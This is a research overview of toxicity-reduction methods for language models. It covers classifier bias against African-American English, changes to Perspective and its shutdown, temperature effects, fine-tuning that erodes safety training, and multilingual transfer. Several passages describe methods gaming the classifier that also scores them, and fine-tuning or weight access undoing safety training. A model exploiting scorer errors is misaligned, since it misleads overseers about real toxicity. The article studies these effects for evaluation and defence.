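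With rejection, the base model can still write a sentence that the classifier wrongly discards, so a developer can fix the error by replacing the classifier. Errors introduced during training are harder to undo because they affect the weights. If a data filter removes harmless text in a dialect, the model has fewer examples from which to learn that dialect. The thresholds that Welbl and colleagues used, between 0.05 and 0.2, make such removals more likely. They note that content moderation usually calls for thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9, and that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias concentrates on that range.

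The reward in RLHF can have the same error. If a reward model scores a dialect lower than standard English, training teaches the language model to avoid that dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) analyzes bias against African-American English in 17 popular reward models. Replacing a toxicity classifier with human preferences therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer reward.

### Text about and by minority groups

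To measure the effect of data filtering, Welbl and colleagues compared their models' losses on Wikipedia sentences about different groups. The unmodified model had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for female actors than for male actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans) and the largest increase after it. Filtering therefore introduced new biases as well as strengthening old ones.

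They also tested tweets in AAE and in White-Aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans. The unmodified model's loss was higher on AAE (5.53, a perplexity of about 252) than on WAE (4.77, about 118). AAE makes up about 0.07% of the documents in C4, the training data. Filtering increased the loss on both, but more on AAE.

Perplexity may not have to rise unevenly across groups. Wang and colleagues found that SGEAT raised it by similar percentages for Hispanic and European Americans. But as the proof about rejection showed, a small difference in loss doesn't rule out a strong bias in what the model writes.

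When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores differed by dialect, but human ratings showed no clear gap. Under Perspective, the unmodified model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 after AAE prompts and 0.59 after WAE prompts. Strict data filtering lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each model and dialect. Their average ratings were 0.11 for AAE and 0.10 for WAE before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.04, so the human ratings don't rule out a moderate difference, but they don't support the large one in the automatic scores.

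### Four methods on dialect and identity mentions

Xu and colleagues tested whether the problem extends beyond data filtering. They applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 medium, using the same set of labelled comments for all four. Their output filter generated ten samples and kept the one that PPLM's classifier rated least toxic.

They then measured perplexity on existing tweets. The identity tweets are non-toxic and mention a minority. The table omits output filtering because it doesn't change the model's own next-token probabilities. The multiples show the increase in perplexity over unmodified GPT-2.

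| Method | Toxic WAE | Non-toxic WAE | Non-toxic AAE | Identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 70 | 62 | 193 | 129 |
| DAPT | 222 (3.2×) | 156 (2.5×) | 540 (2.8×) | 425 (3.3×) |
| PPLM | 160 (2.3×) | 133 (2.1×) | 425 (2.2×) | 555 (4.3×) |
| GeDi | 202 (2.9×) | 95 (1.5×) | 328 (1.7×) | 384 (3.0×) |

All three methods raised perplexity at least as much on harmless tweets that mention minorities as on toxic ones, although detoxification should ideally raise it only on the toxic tweets. PPLM did worst on the harmless tweets, with an increase of 4.3 times compared with 2.3 times on toxic tweets.

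The evidence about dialect is weaker. Xu and colleagues describe the perplexity increase on AAE as disproportionately large, which is true in absolute terms. With DAPT, for example, perplexity rose by 347 points on AAE and 94 on non-toxic WAE. But GPT-2 started with much higher perplexity on AAE, so the relative increases (2.8 and 2.5 times) are close. Some of the increase on all the tweets is probably unrelated to toxicity, since the training data for these methods was online comments, not tweets.

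GeDi's figures in this table look better than they would at its usual exponent of 30. The researchers lowered the exponent to 0.3 because 30 made perplexity almost infinite. In a separate test, they raised the exponent in steps from zero to a value still far below 30, and the ratio of AAE perplexity to WAE perplexity rose from 3.1 to 384.5. The exponent multiplies the logarithm of every penalty, so the ratio grows roughly exponentially even if the guide's bias stays constant.

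Crowdworkers also compared the methods' output with unmodified GPT-2's, using 50 tweet openings in each dialect. They rated all four methods' output less toxic, but only DAPT's was not rated less fluent. GeDi did worst on relevance, with more than 80% of annotators finding its output less on topic than GPT-2's. All four methods stayed on topic less well after AAE prompts than after WAE prompts, and GeDi won only half as many topicality comparisons. For one AAE tweet about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, GeDi produced "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u", while its continuation of the WAE version was at least grammatical.

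PPLM did worst on identity mentions, and GeDi probably did worst overall, given the human ratings and the low exponent it needed. Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of African American English may have to change how they write to get useful answers from a detoxified model. They also cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Would a less biased classifier help?

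Welbl and colleagues reply that the trade-off may be avoidable if researchers can build less biased classifiers. This is reasonable, since both studies attribute much of the harm to classifier errors. Xu and colleagues suggest improving annotation and using training methods that tolerate biased data, but note that the best debiasing methods of the time were far from perfect.

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied the idea using reinforcement learning. They trained a toxicity classifier on several related tasks at once to make it less sensitive to identity words, and used it as the reward for the smallest GPT-2. They report lower toxicity than earlier methods, including after prompts that mention particular social groups. That is encouraging, but the score mainly measures whether the model insults these groups,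 so a model could also get a low score by changing the subject.

Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, try to separate a word's own effect on the toxicity score from the effect of the words around it. They hide the word, fill the gap with replacements from a language model, and measure the average change in the score. In their example, "[group] people are stupid" scores 0.92. Replacing the group's name lowers the score to 0.88 on average, an effect of 0.04, while replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, an effect of 0.87. They average each word's effects over many sentences and fine-tune the language model to avoid words with high averages.

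The method corrects for words that only appear near insults, but it still depends on the classifier that scores the sentences. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw found in its own early tests that Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. If a classifier gave that sentence 0.8 and "I am a tall man" 0.1, the replacement test would attribute the difference to "gay". Because the method gives each word a single value, it also can't detect hostility that depends on context.

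Madhavan and colleagues report that their method produces less toxicity and less unintended bias than other methods. Like Faal and colleagues, they tested bias with BOLD, a set of prompts about different groups, which doesn't cover dialects. A more direct test would repeat Xu and colleagues' experiment with an ordinary classifier and a debiased one, adjust both until human raters found the outputs equally toxic, and compare the damage to AAE and identity mentions.

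### Steering and scoring with the same classifier

A method can also improve its score without reducing toxicity if the classifier that steers it also evaluates it. Suppose every text deserves a score of 0.5, but the classifier is equally likely to score it 0.3 or 0.7. Best-of-4 returns a text with a score of 0.3 unless all four score 0.7, so the average score falls from 0.5 to 0.325. The texts are no less toxic, and a second classifier with independent errors would still give them an average of 0.5.

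Reinforcement learning can exploit such errors more thoroughly because the model can learn which toxic wording the classifier scores too low. This is one reason to distrust Quark's and PPO's lead over DExperts, since both were trained using Perspective's scores.

Welbl and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using BERT to reject outputs and Perspective to evaluate them. Even on text that BERT had filtered, its scores correlated better with human ratings (0.62) than Perspective's did (0.35). The scorer used for steering can therefore be the more accurate one, but human ratings are needed to find out.

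Two different classifiers can also make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar labels. Hartmann and colleagues note that many toxicity datasets use the annotation scheme behind Perspective. The models that guide DExperts were trained on human labels, not on Perspective's scores as they say, but those labels came from a dataset by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so some errors may overlap.

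The overlap is most serious when developers use the same classifier to filter training data and evaluate the resulting model. If Perspective removes harmless AAE, the model learns to write less of it, and its toxicity score from Perspective falls as a result. Hartmann and colleagues argue that such errors then go unnoticed in both filtering and evaluation. In their survey of 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models.

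### How updates to Perspective changed old results

Even a separate scorer is unreliable if it changes without notice. In February 2023, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* re-scored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a 46% drop by these counts, although the paper gives 49%.

Many of the score changes look like corrections. One prompt had scored 0.87 partly because it contained the name of an Indonesian football club, Semen Padang, and its score fell to 0.01. "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some misspelled swearwords rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9. Even if the new scores are more accurate, they can't be compared directly with earlier results.

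Researchers usually score new continuations with the current version of Perspective but keep the prompts' 2020 toxic and non-toxic labels. The "toxic" group therefore includes thousands of prompts that the current version scores as non-toxic, which makes models look less toxic than they would with consistent scoring.

Re-scoring also changed the rankings on HELM, a public benchmark that had scored 37 language models at different times over about six months. When the researchers re-scored the same saved outputs, the share rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The paper recommends that researchers publish their models' outputs, date every score, and re-score older outputs before comparing methods. For benchmarks that keep adding models, it suggests re-scoring a fixed set of texts each time to detect changes in scoring.

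### After Perspective closes

These remedies depend on access to Perspective, which Jigsaw will shut down after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new method's output with Perspective or check an old score. Comparing old and new methods will require scoring the outputs of both with another classifier, and regenerating the old outputs if they weren't saved.

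Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier's decisions with Perspective's on the same texts, but it can't provide scores for text that a model writes in 2027.

They list ten requirements for a replacement. A classifier should have fixed, citable versions and a clear statement of what it measures and where it stops being valid. It should account for who is speaking and who is the target, and its score should reflect how much people agree that a text is toxic. It should also be independent of the systems it evaluates, with open weights, training data and annotation instructions. Some of these aims conflict. Recording speakers, targets and annotators' backgrounds would help explain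 biases but also mean collecting more personal data about vulnerable people.

In their assessment, no available alternative even combines fixed versions with a clearly limited definition of toxicity. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it reflects the definition used to label them. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service can change while the model name stays the same, as Perspective did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two guard models with open weights, take their definition from a written policy in the prompt. This makes them more flexible, but scores from two papers with different policies would measure different things.

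Until something better exists, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with open weights. Human labelling is expensive and can also be hard on annotators. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, 62% said rating toxic text affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without it.

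## Which methods keep working when conditions change?

Most of the experiments so far used a temperature of about 1, English prompts, short continuations and a base model with no later changes. Changing any of these conditions can change which method works best. In a 2026 test at low temperature, RAD remained effective while DExperts and SASA had little effect. Preference training in English also reduced toxicity in many other languages, but later fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of the benefit of earlier training.

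### Low temperature

Saglam and Kalogerias re-ran several decoding methods on GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1, which they consider closer to how chat services run. They used the 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sampled three 20-token continuations for each. TIDE, in the last row, is their own method.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 4.13 |
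| SASA, β = 100 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.046 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.003 | 5.53 |

Softmax divides every logit by the temperature, so a temperature of 0.1 makes the gaps between logits ten times larger. In the earlier example, "Everyone says the new manager is", the base logits were 2.0 for "stupid", 1.5 for "friendly" and 1.0 for "young". The table shows the probability of "stupid" after a decoder lowers its logit by different amounts.

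| Change to the logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| −0.2 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

At T = 1, even a small correction helps a little. The gap between "stupid" and "friendly" is 0.5. At T = 0.1, a correction smaller than this gap leaves the insult almost certain, while a larger one nearly eliminates it. Steering at low temperature therefore works only if it changes which token ranks first. If a program applies the temperature before adding the correction, the correction has to be ten times as large at T = 0.1 to have the same effect.

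The methods differ greatly in the size of their corrections, and ordering them from largest to smallest matches the order of the results. With β = 100, RAD lowers a token's logit by 50 relative to a token that scores 0.5 higher. GeDi's exponent of 30 turns a drop in the posterior from 0.5 to 0.2 into a logit difference of about 27. DExperts lowered the logit of "stupid" by 3 in the earlier example. SASA divides a fixed total among all candidates, so with β = 100 and 1,000 candidates it adds an average of 0.1 to each.

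A larger β can help SASA reduce toxicity, but it makes the text less fluent. On Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, β = 300 lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.547 to 0.397 and raised perplexity from 3.36 to 6.17.

Temperature doesn't fully explain SASA's poor results. Saglam and Kalogerias also tested two models at a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt. On GPT-2 Large, SASA with β = 100 lowered toxicity probability from 0.991 to 0.443, while RAD lowered it to 0.226. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, SASA lowered it only from 0.637 to 0.595, while RAD lowered it to 0.492.

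The re-run also reverses a comparison from the original SASA paper. On AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, Ko and colleagues reported toxicity scores of 0.142 for SASA and 0.264 for RAD. In the re-run, using Llama 3.1-8B at low temperature, RAD did better, scoring 0.146 to SASA's 0.189 at similar perplexity.

The difficult prompts could also explain DExperts' poor result, since the test at temperature 1 didn't include DExperts. But the averages Wang and colleagues published for their 1.3-billion-parameter model imply that DExperts lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts from almost 90% to a little over 40%. They used different prompts and guides, so this only suggests that low temperature was the main obstacle.

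Training-time methods can work better at a low temperature. After DPO, the swearword in Lee and colleagues' example still ranked third, so a program that always takes the most likely token would never choose it, while sampling at temperature 1 sometimes would. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested models at temperature 0 and found that four models trained by their developers to follow instructions produced between 32% and 91% fewer toxic outputs than their base models. A low-temperature test can therefore make a trained model look safer than it is when users sample at higher temperatures.

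### How TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings

TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings) leaves the decoding unchanged and alters the model's input. A language model first converts each prompt token into a list of numbers called an embedding. TIDE searches for nearby numbers that lead to a less toxic continuation:

1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the result.
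2. The program adds random noise to the embeddings, and the model writes another continuation for Perspective to score. It does this 8 times, or 16 times for Llama 3.1-8B.
3. The program uses the changes in score to estimate which direction raises toxicity.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, and pulls them back if they have moved too far from the original.
5. It stops once the new continuation scores below 0.5, and otherwise repeats the procedure, up to ten times.

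The estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/N) Σᵢ Uᵢ · (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ

Here X is the prompt's embeddings, Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ is one of N random noise patterns, and μ is the size of the noise. The estimate moves towards patterns that raise the score and away from patterns that lower it. TIDE needs no gradients from the model or the classifier. When Saglam and Kalogerias converted the adjusted embeddings back into tokens, they got the original prompt every time, so the adjustments were too small to change any words.

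TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 partly follows from its design, because it keeps searching until Perspective scores the text below 0.5 and is then evaluated with the same classifier and threshold. In this respect it is similar to classifier rejection. On GPT-2 Large it needed 3.17 rounds on average, or about 29 continuations for each one it returned. The right way to judge how much the estimated gradient contributes would be to compare TIDE with ordinary resampling, using the same number of attempts. At a temperature of 0.1, resampling would often produce the same text again, so changing the embeddings probably helps by adding variety.

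TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 Large was much smaller when Detoxify scored the continuations instead of Perspective. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.156 for TIDE and 0.209 for RAD under Perspective, but 0.114 and 0.121 under Detoxify, at similar perplexity. On Qwen3-4B, however, TIDE kept a clear lead under Detoxify, at 0.091 compared with 0.237.

TIDE is also slower, averaging 9.0 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1-8B compared with 1.0 for RAD. Its median was 3.3 seconds, but a few difficult prompts needed many more rounds and raised the average. At temperature 1, TIDE reached a toxicity probability of 0.000 on both models tested. Individual scores are noisier at that temperature, so Saglam and Kalogerias averaged eight continuations for every measurement, which increased the continuations needed per round from 9 to 72.

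### Fine-tuning a model after detoxification

Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune a released model for a particular task or language. Hawkins and colleagues did this with Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers that is not meant to contain toxic text. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

They then tested the models on 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 with high scores for severe toxicity, and 400 about race, age, gender or religion. The table shows the share of continuations that a hate-speech classifier labeled toxic.

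| Model | Base model | After the developer's training | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Three of the four models lost most or all of the improvement, and Gemma-2B became more toxic than its base model. Toxicity also rose in two small Microsoft models, from 3.5% to 6.6% in Phi-3 and from 3.9% to 6.4% in Phi-3.5. Of the four, only Llama-2-7B kept its improvement, which had been the smallest in relative terms.

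Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations. The models may lose the effects of their safety training and return to the toxicity of the base model, or they may all move towards a level set by the new data. The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. Gemma-2B had the least toxic base model but was the most toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly, and the reverse was true of Llama-2-7B. With only four models, this could be chance. Another possibility is that Dolly made the models more likely to continue an offensive sentence than to object to it.

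Models that other people had fine-tuned and published were just as unpredictable. One version of Phi-3 had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, up from 3.5% for the original. On the severe prompts, a Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B was more toxic than the original (10.2% compared with 7.2%), and a German version was less toxic (5.7%). None of the published models came with safety test results.

Newer studies confirm that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training, but they measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, not how toxic its output is. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that Llama 2 and Mistral complied more often after training on harmless maths, sentiment or programming data. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) took models that refused every request in a harmful set and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. Choosing examples that conflicted little with the safety training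 lowered one model's compliance rate from 83% to 54%.

Compliance and toxicity don't always change together. One published version of Gemma-2-2B was modified to stop refusing requests, yet its share of toxic outputs rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. The compliance studies are therefore indirect evidence about toxicity.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several possible reasons safety training is so fragile. It may affect mainly the first few tokens of an answer, depend on a small part of the weights, or be easily overridden by patterns from the much larger pretraining data. The paper also notes that toxicity detectors can't filter out the examples that weaken safety training, because those examples look harmless. This fragility fits the finding that DPO reduces toxicity through many tiny changes and leaves the toxic vectors in place.

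### Reattaching a decoder to the fine-tuned model

A developer who fine-tunes the base model can reuse the guides in GeDi and DExperts, the reward model in RAD and the classifier used for rejection without retraining them, as long as the new model's vocabulary is still compatible. Methods that use the base model's hidden states need more work. PPLM needs a retrained classifier, and SASA needs a new boundary between toxic and non-toxic states, which is quick to compute.

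The same correction can leave more toxic text after the base model is fine-tuned. Suppose fine-tuning raises the base logit of "stupid" in the manager example from 2.0 to 4.0. DExperts still lowers it by 3, because both guides receive the same text as before and make the same predictions. The probability of "stupid" falls from 0.88 to 0.14, whereas with the original model it fell from 0.51 to 0.02. The developer may therefore need a larger α, which could affect fluency.

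RAD's results on different base models are encouraging because replacing the model is usually a bigger change than fine-tuning it. Saglam and Kalogerias tested RAD on four models at a temperature of 0.1 with the same challenging prompts. The table gives the results for β = 100.

| Base model | Toxicity probability, unmodified | With RAD | Perplexity, unmodified | With RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.639 | 0.046 | 4.13 | 7.21 |
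| Gemma 2-2B | 0.588 | 0.069 | 3.36 | 5.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.295 | 0.054 | 4.28 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.617 | 0.069 | 3.54 | 6.07 |

RAD removed 82% to 93% of the toxicity on all four models and raised perplexity by 65% to 78%. Its effect varied less across models than in Deng and Raffel's tests, where RAD worked less well on LLaMA than on GPT-2. But they used temperature 1 and easier prompts, and the Qwen3-4B result at temperature 1 shows that RAD can still be weak on a newer model.

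The other decoding methods are harder to use with other language models. Saglam and Kalogerias ran GeDi and DExperts only on GPT-2 because the available versions depend on components built for that model.

Developers must repeat training-time methods for each new base model, but they can reuse the data. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models with DPO on the English text pairs that Lee and colleagues had made with GPT-2. Toxicity probability fell by between 59% and 92%. Training took less than 12 hours for the two smallest models and about a day for most of the others.

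### Other languages

Li and colleagues tested those six models in 17 languages, although the DPO training used only English. They gave each model toxic prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual set of professionally translated and newly written prompts, and sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens at a temperature of 0.9. The table shows averages over all 17 languages for four of the models.

| Model | Toxicity probability before | After English DPO | Perplexity before | After English DPO |
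|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.74 | 23.68 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.07 | 21.59 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.27 | 19.93 |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.84 | 18.32 |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of the weights to save memory. Perplexity rose by 13% to 26% in these four models, and Aya-23's text became noticeably less varied. BLOOM's scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages hardly changed.

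Training on English text carries over to other languages because the models partly share their representation of toxicity across languages. Li and colleagues used English text to find 36 neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words, some of which promote words with similar meanings in several languages. Suppressing all 36 lowered average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. However, Yang and colleagues' results on DPO suggest that such neurons account for only part of the effect of training.

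English training reduced toxicity least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, which made up relatively little of mGPT's pretraining data. To measure how closely a language matches English inside the model, the researchers tested whether a sentence's internal representation could be used to identify its English translation. Matching accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so a developer could use it to predict where English training will help least.

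Ordinary fine-tuning carries over much less reliably than DPO. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, trained models on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language and tested them in several. For Aya Expanse, a model with 8 billion parameters, the average toxicity score was about 23 out of 100 before training. Training on Spanish lowered it by 10.4 points and German by 9.3, but English raised it by 2.0 and Hindi by 9.6. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 2.34 points for English, but in its table that figure belongs to Arabic.)

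Differences in training data may explain much of the contrast. DPO used thousands of toxic texts as examples to avoid, as well as polite ones to prefer, whereas the fine-tuning used only 300 neutral sentences. Like DAPT, this kind of fine-tuning discourages toxic words only indirectly.

Decoding methods need a guide or classifier that works in each language. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) trained DExperts guides on comments in several languages and used them to steer mGPT. With original comments in English and five other widely used languages, expected maximum toxicity fell by 28%, from 0.37 to 0.27. The reduction ranged from 16% in Portuguese to 44% in Russian.

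Researchers translated 13,000 English comments each into Arabic, Hindi and Korean. When every language had translations of the same comments, DExperts lowered toxicity in these three languages by only about 12%. When each language had translations of different comments, the reduction rose to 43%, slightly more than in the widely used languages. The improvement apparently came from training the guide models on more varied examples, which helped across languages.

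They also tested Goodtriever, which uses the DExperts formula but replaces the two guides with searchable collections of toxic and non-toxic text. It reduced toxicity by 31% in the three languages that had the same translated comments. Adding a language requires suitable text but no training. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies the lack of good multilingual experts as a bottleneck for steering with guides.

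Preference training reduced mGPT's toxicity more than DExperts did. DPO on English data lowered expected maximum toxicity by 69%, from 0.502 to 0.157, while DExperts lowered it by between 24% and about 40% with data in every language tested. The studies used different prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both also measured toxicity with Perspective, which covers only 18 languages and scores them inconsistently, so Pozzobon and colleagues compared each language with its own starting level. Neither study tested the languages with the least training data, where DPO on English data would probably help least.

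### More toxic prompts

Difficult prompts reduce the fluency of text produced with decoding methods more clearly than they reduce the methods' ability to remove toxicity. The table compares results for GPT-2 Large at a temperature of 0.1 on AttaQ, where the model produced little toxic text, and on the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method | AttaQ: toxicity probability | AttaQ: perplexity | Challenging: toxicity probability | Challenging: perplexity |
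|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.072 | 3.36 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.057 | 3.38 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.045 | 3.54 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.005 | 3.98 | 0.046 | 7.21 |

RAD lowered toxicity probability by 93% on both AttaQ and the challenging prompts, but raised perplexity by 18% on AttaQ and 75% on the challenging prompts. GeDi shows a similar pattern, probably because fewer of the natural continuations of the challenging prompts are harmless. With RAD, nearly one in 20 challenging prompts still led to a toxic continuation.

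Severe prompts did not consistently change how well training reduced toxicity in the models that Hawkins and colleagues tested. The developer's training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of toxic outputs by about half on both severe prompts (from 14.0% to 7.2%) and random ones (from 2.1% to 1.0%). For Llama-2-7B, it halved the share on severe prompts but raised it slightly on random ones, from 2.2% to 2.8%.

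### Longer texts

A method that rarely produces toxic text in 20-token continuations can do so much more often in full answers. If each stretch of 20 tokens has a 0.5% chance of being toxic, and the chances are independent, a 300-token answer will contain something toxic about 7% of the time. This applies equally to training-time and decoding methods.

Text length also affects the methods differently. GeDi's penalty on a new word weakens as the text grows, while DExperts' penalty stays the same. TIDE adjusts only the prompt and must generate many full continuations. At the rate measured on GPT-2 Large, a 300-token answer would require generating about 8,600 tokens. Training adds no computation per token, but if safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, as some fine-tuning work suggests, it may protect the rest of a long answer less. Hawkins and colleagues generated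 up to 50 tokens, and the other experiments in this section that specify a length used 20, so none of them measures toxicity in answers of several hundred tokens.

### Who controls the model

People who deliberately try to provoke toxic output can get around both training-time methods and controlled decoding, so good results on ordinary prompts are weak evidence that a method will resist attack.

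Whoever runs a model's weights decides whether to use an external decoder or classifier. A company that offers a model only through its own service can apply one to every request, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. A reduction in toxicity achieved by training remains in the downloaded model, but removing it takes little effort. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a single modest GPU through Google Colab, an online computing service, and unintentionally made most of them more toxic.
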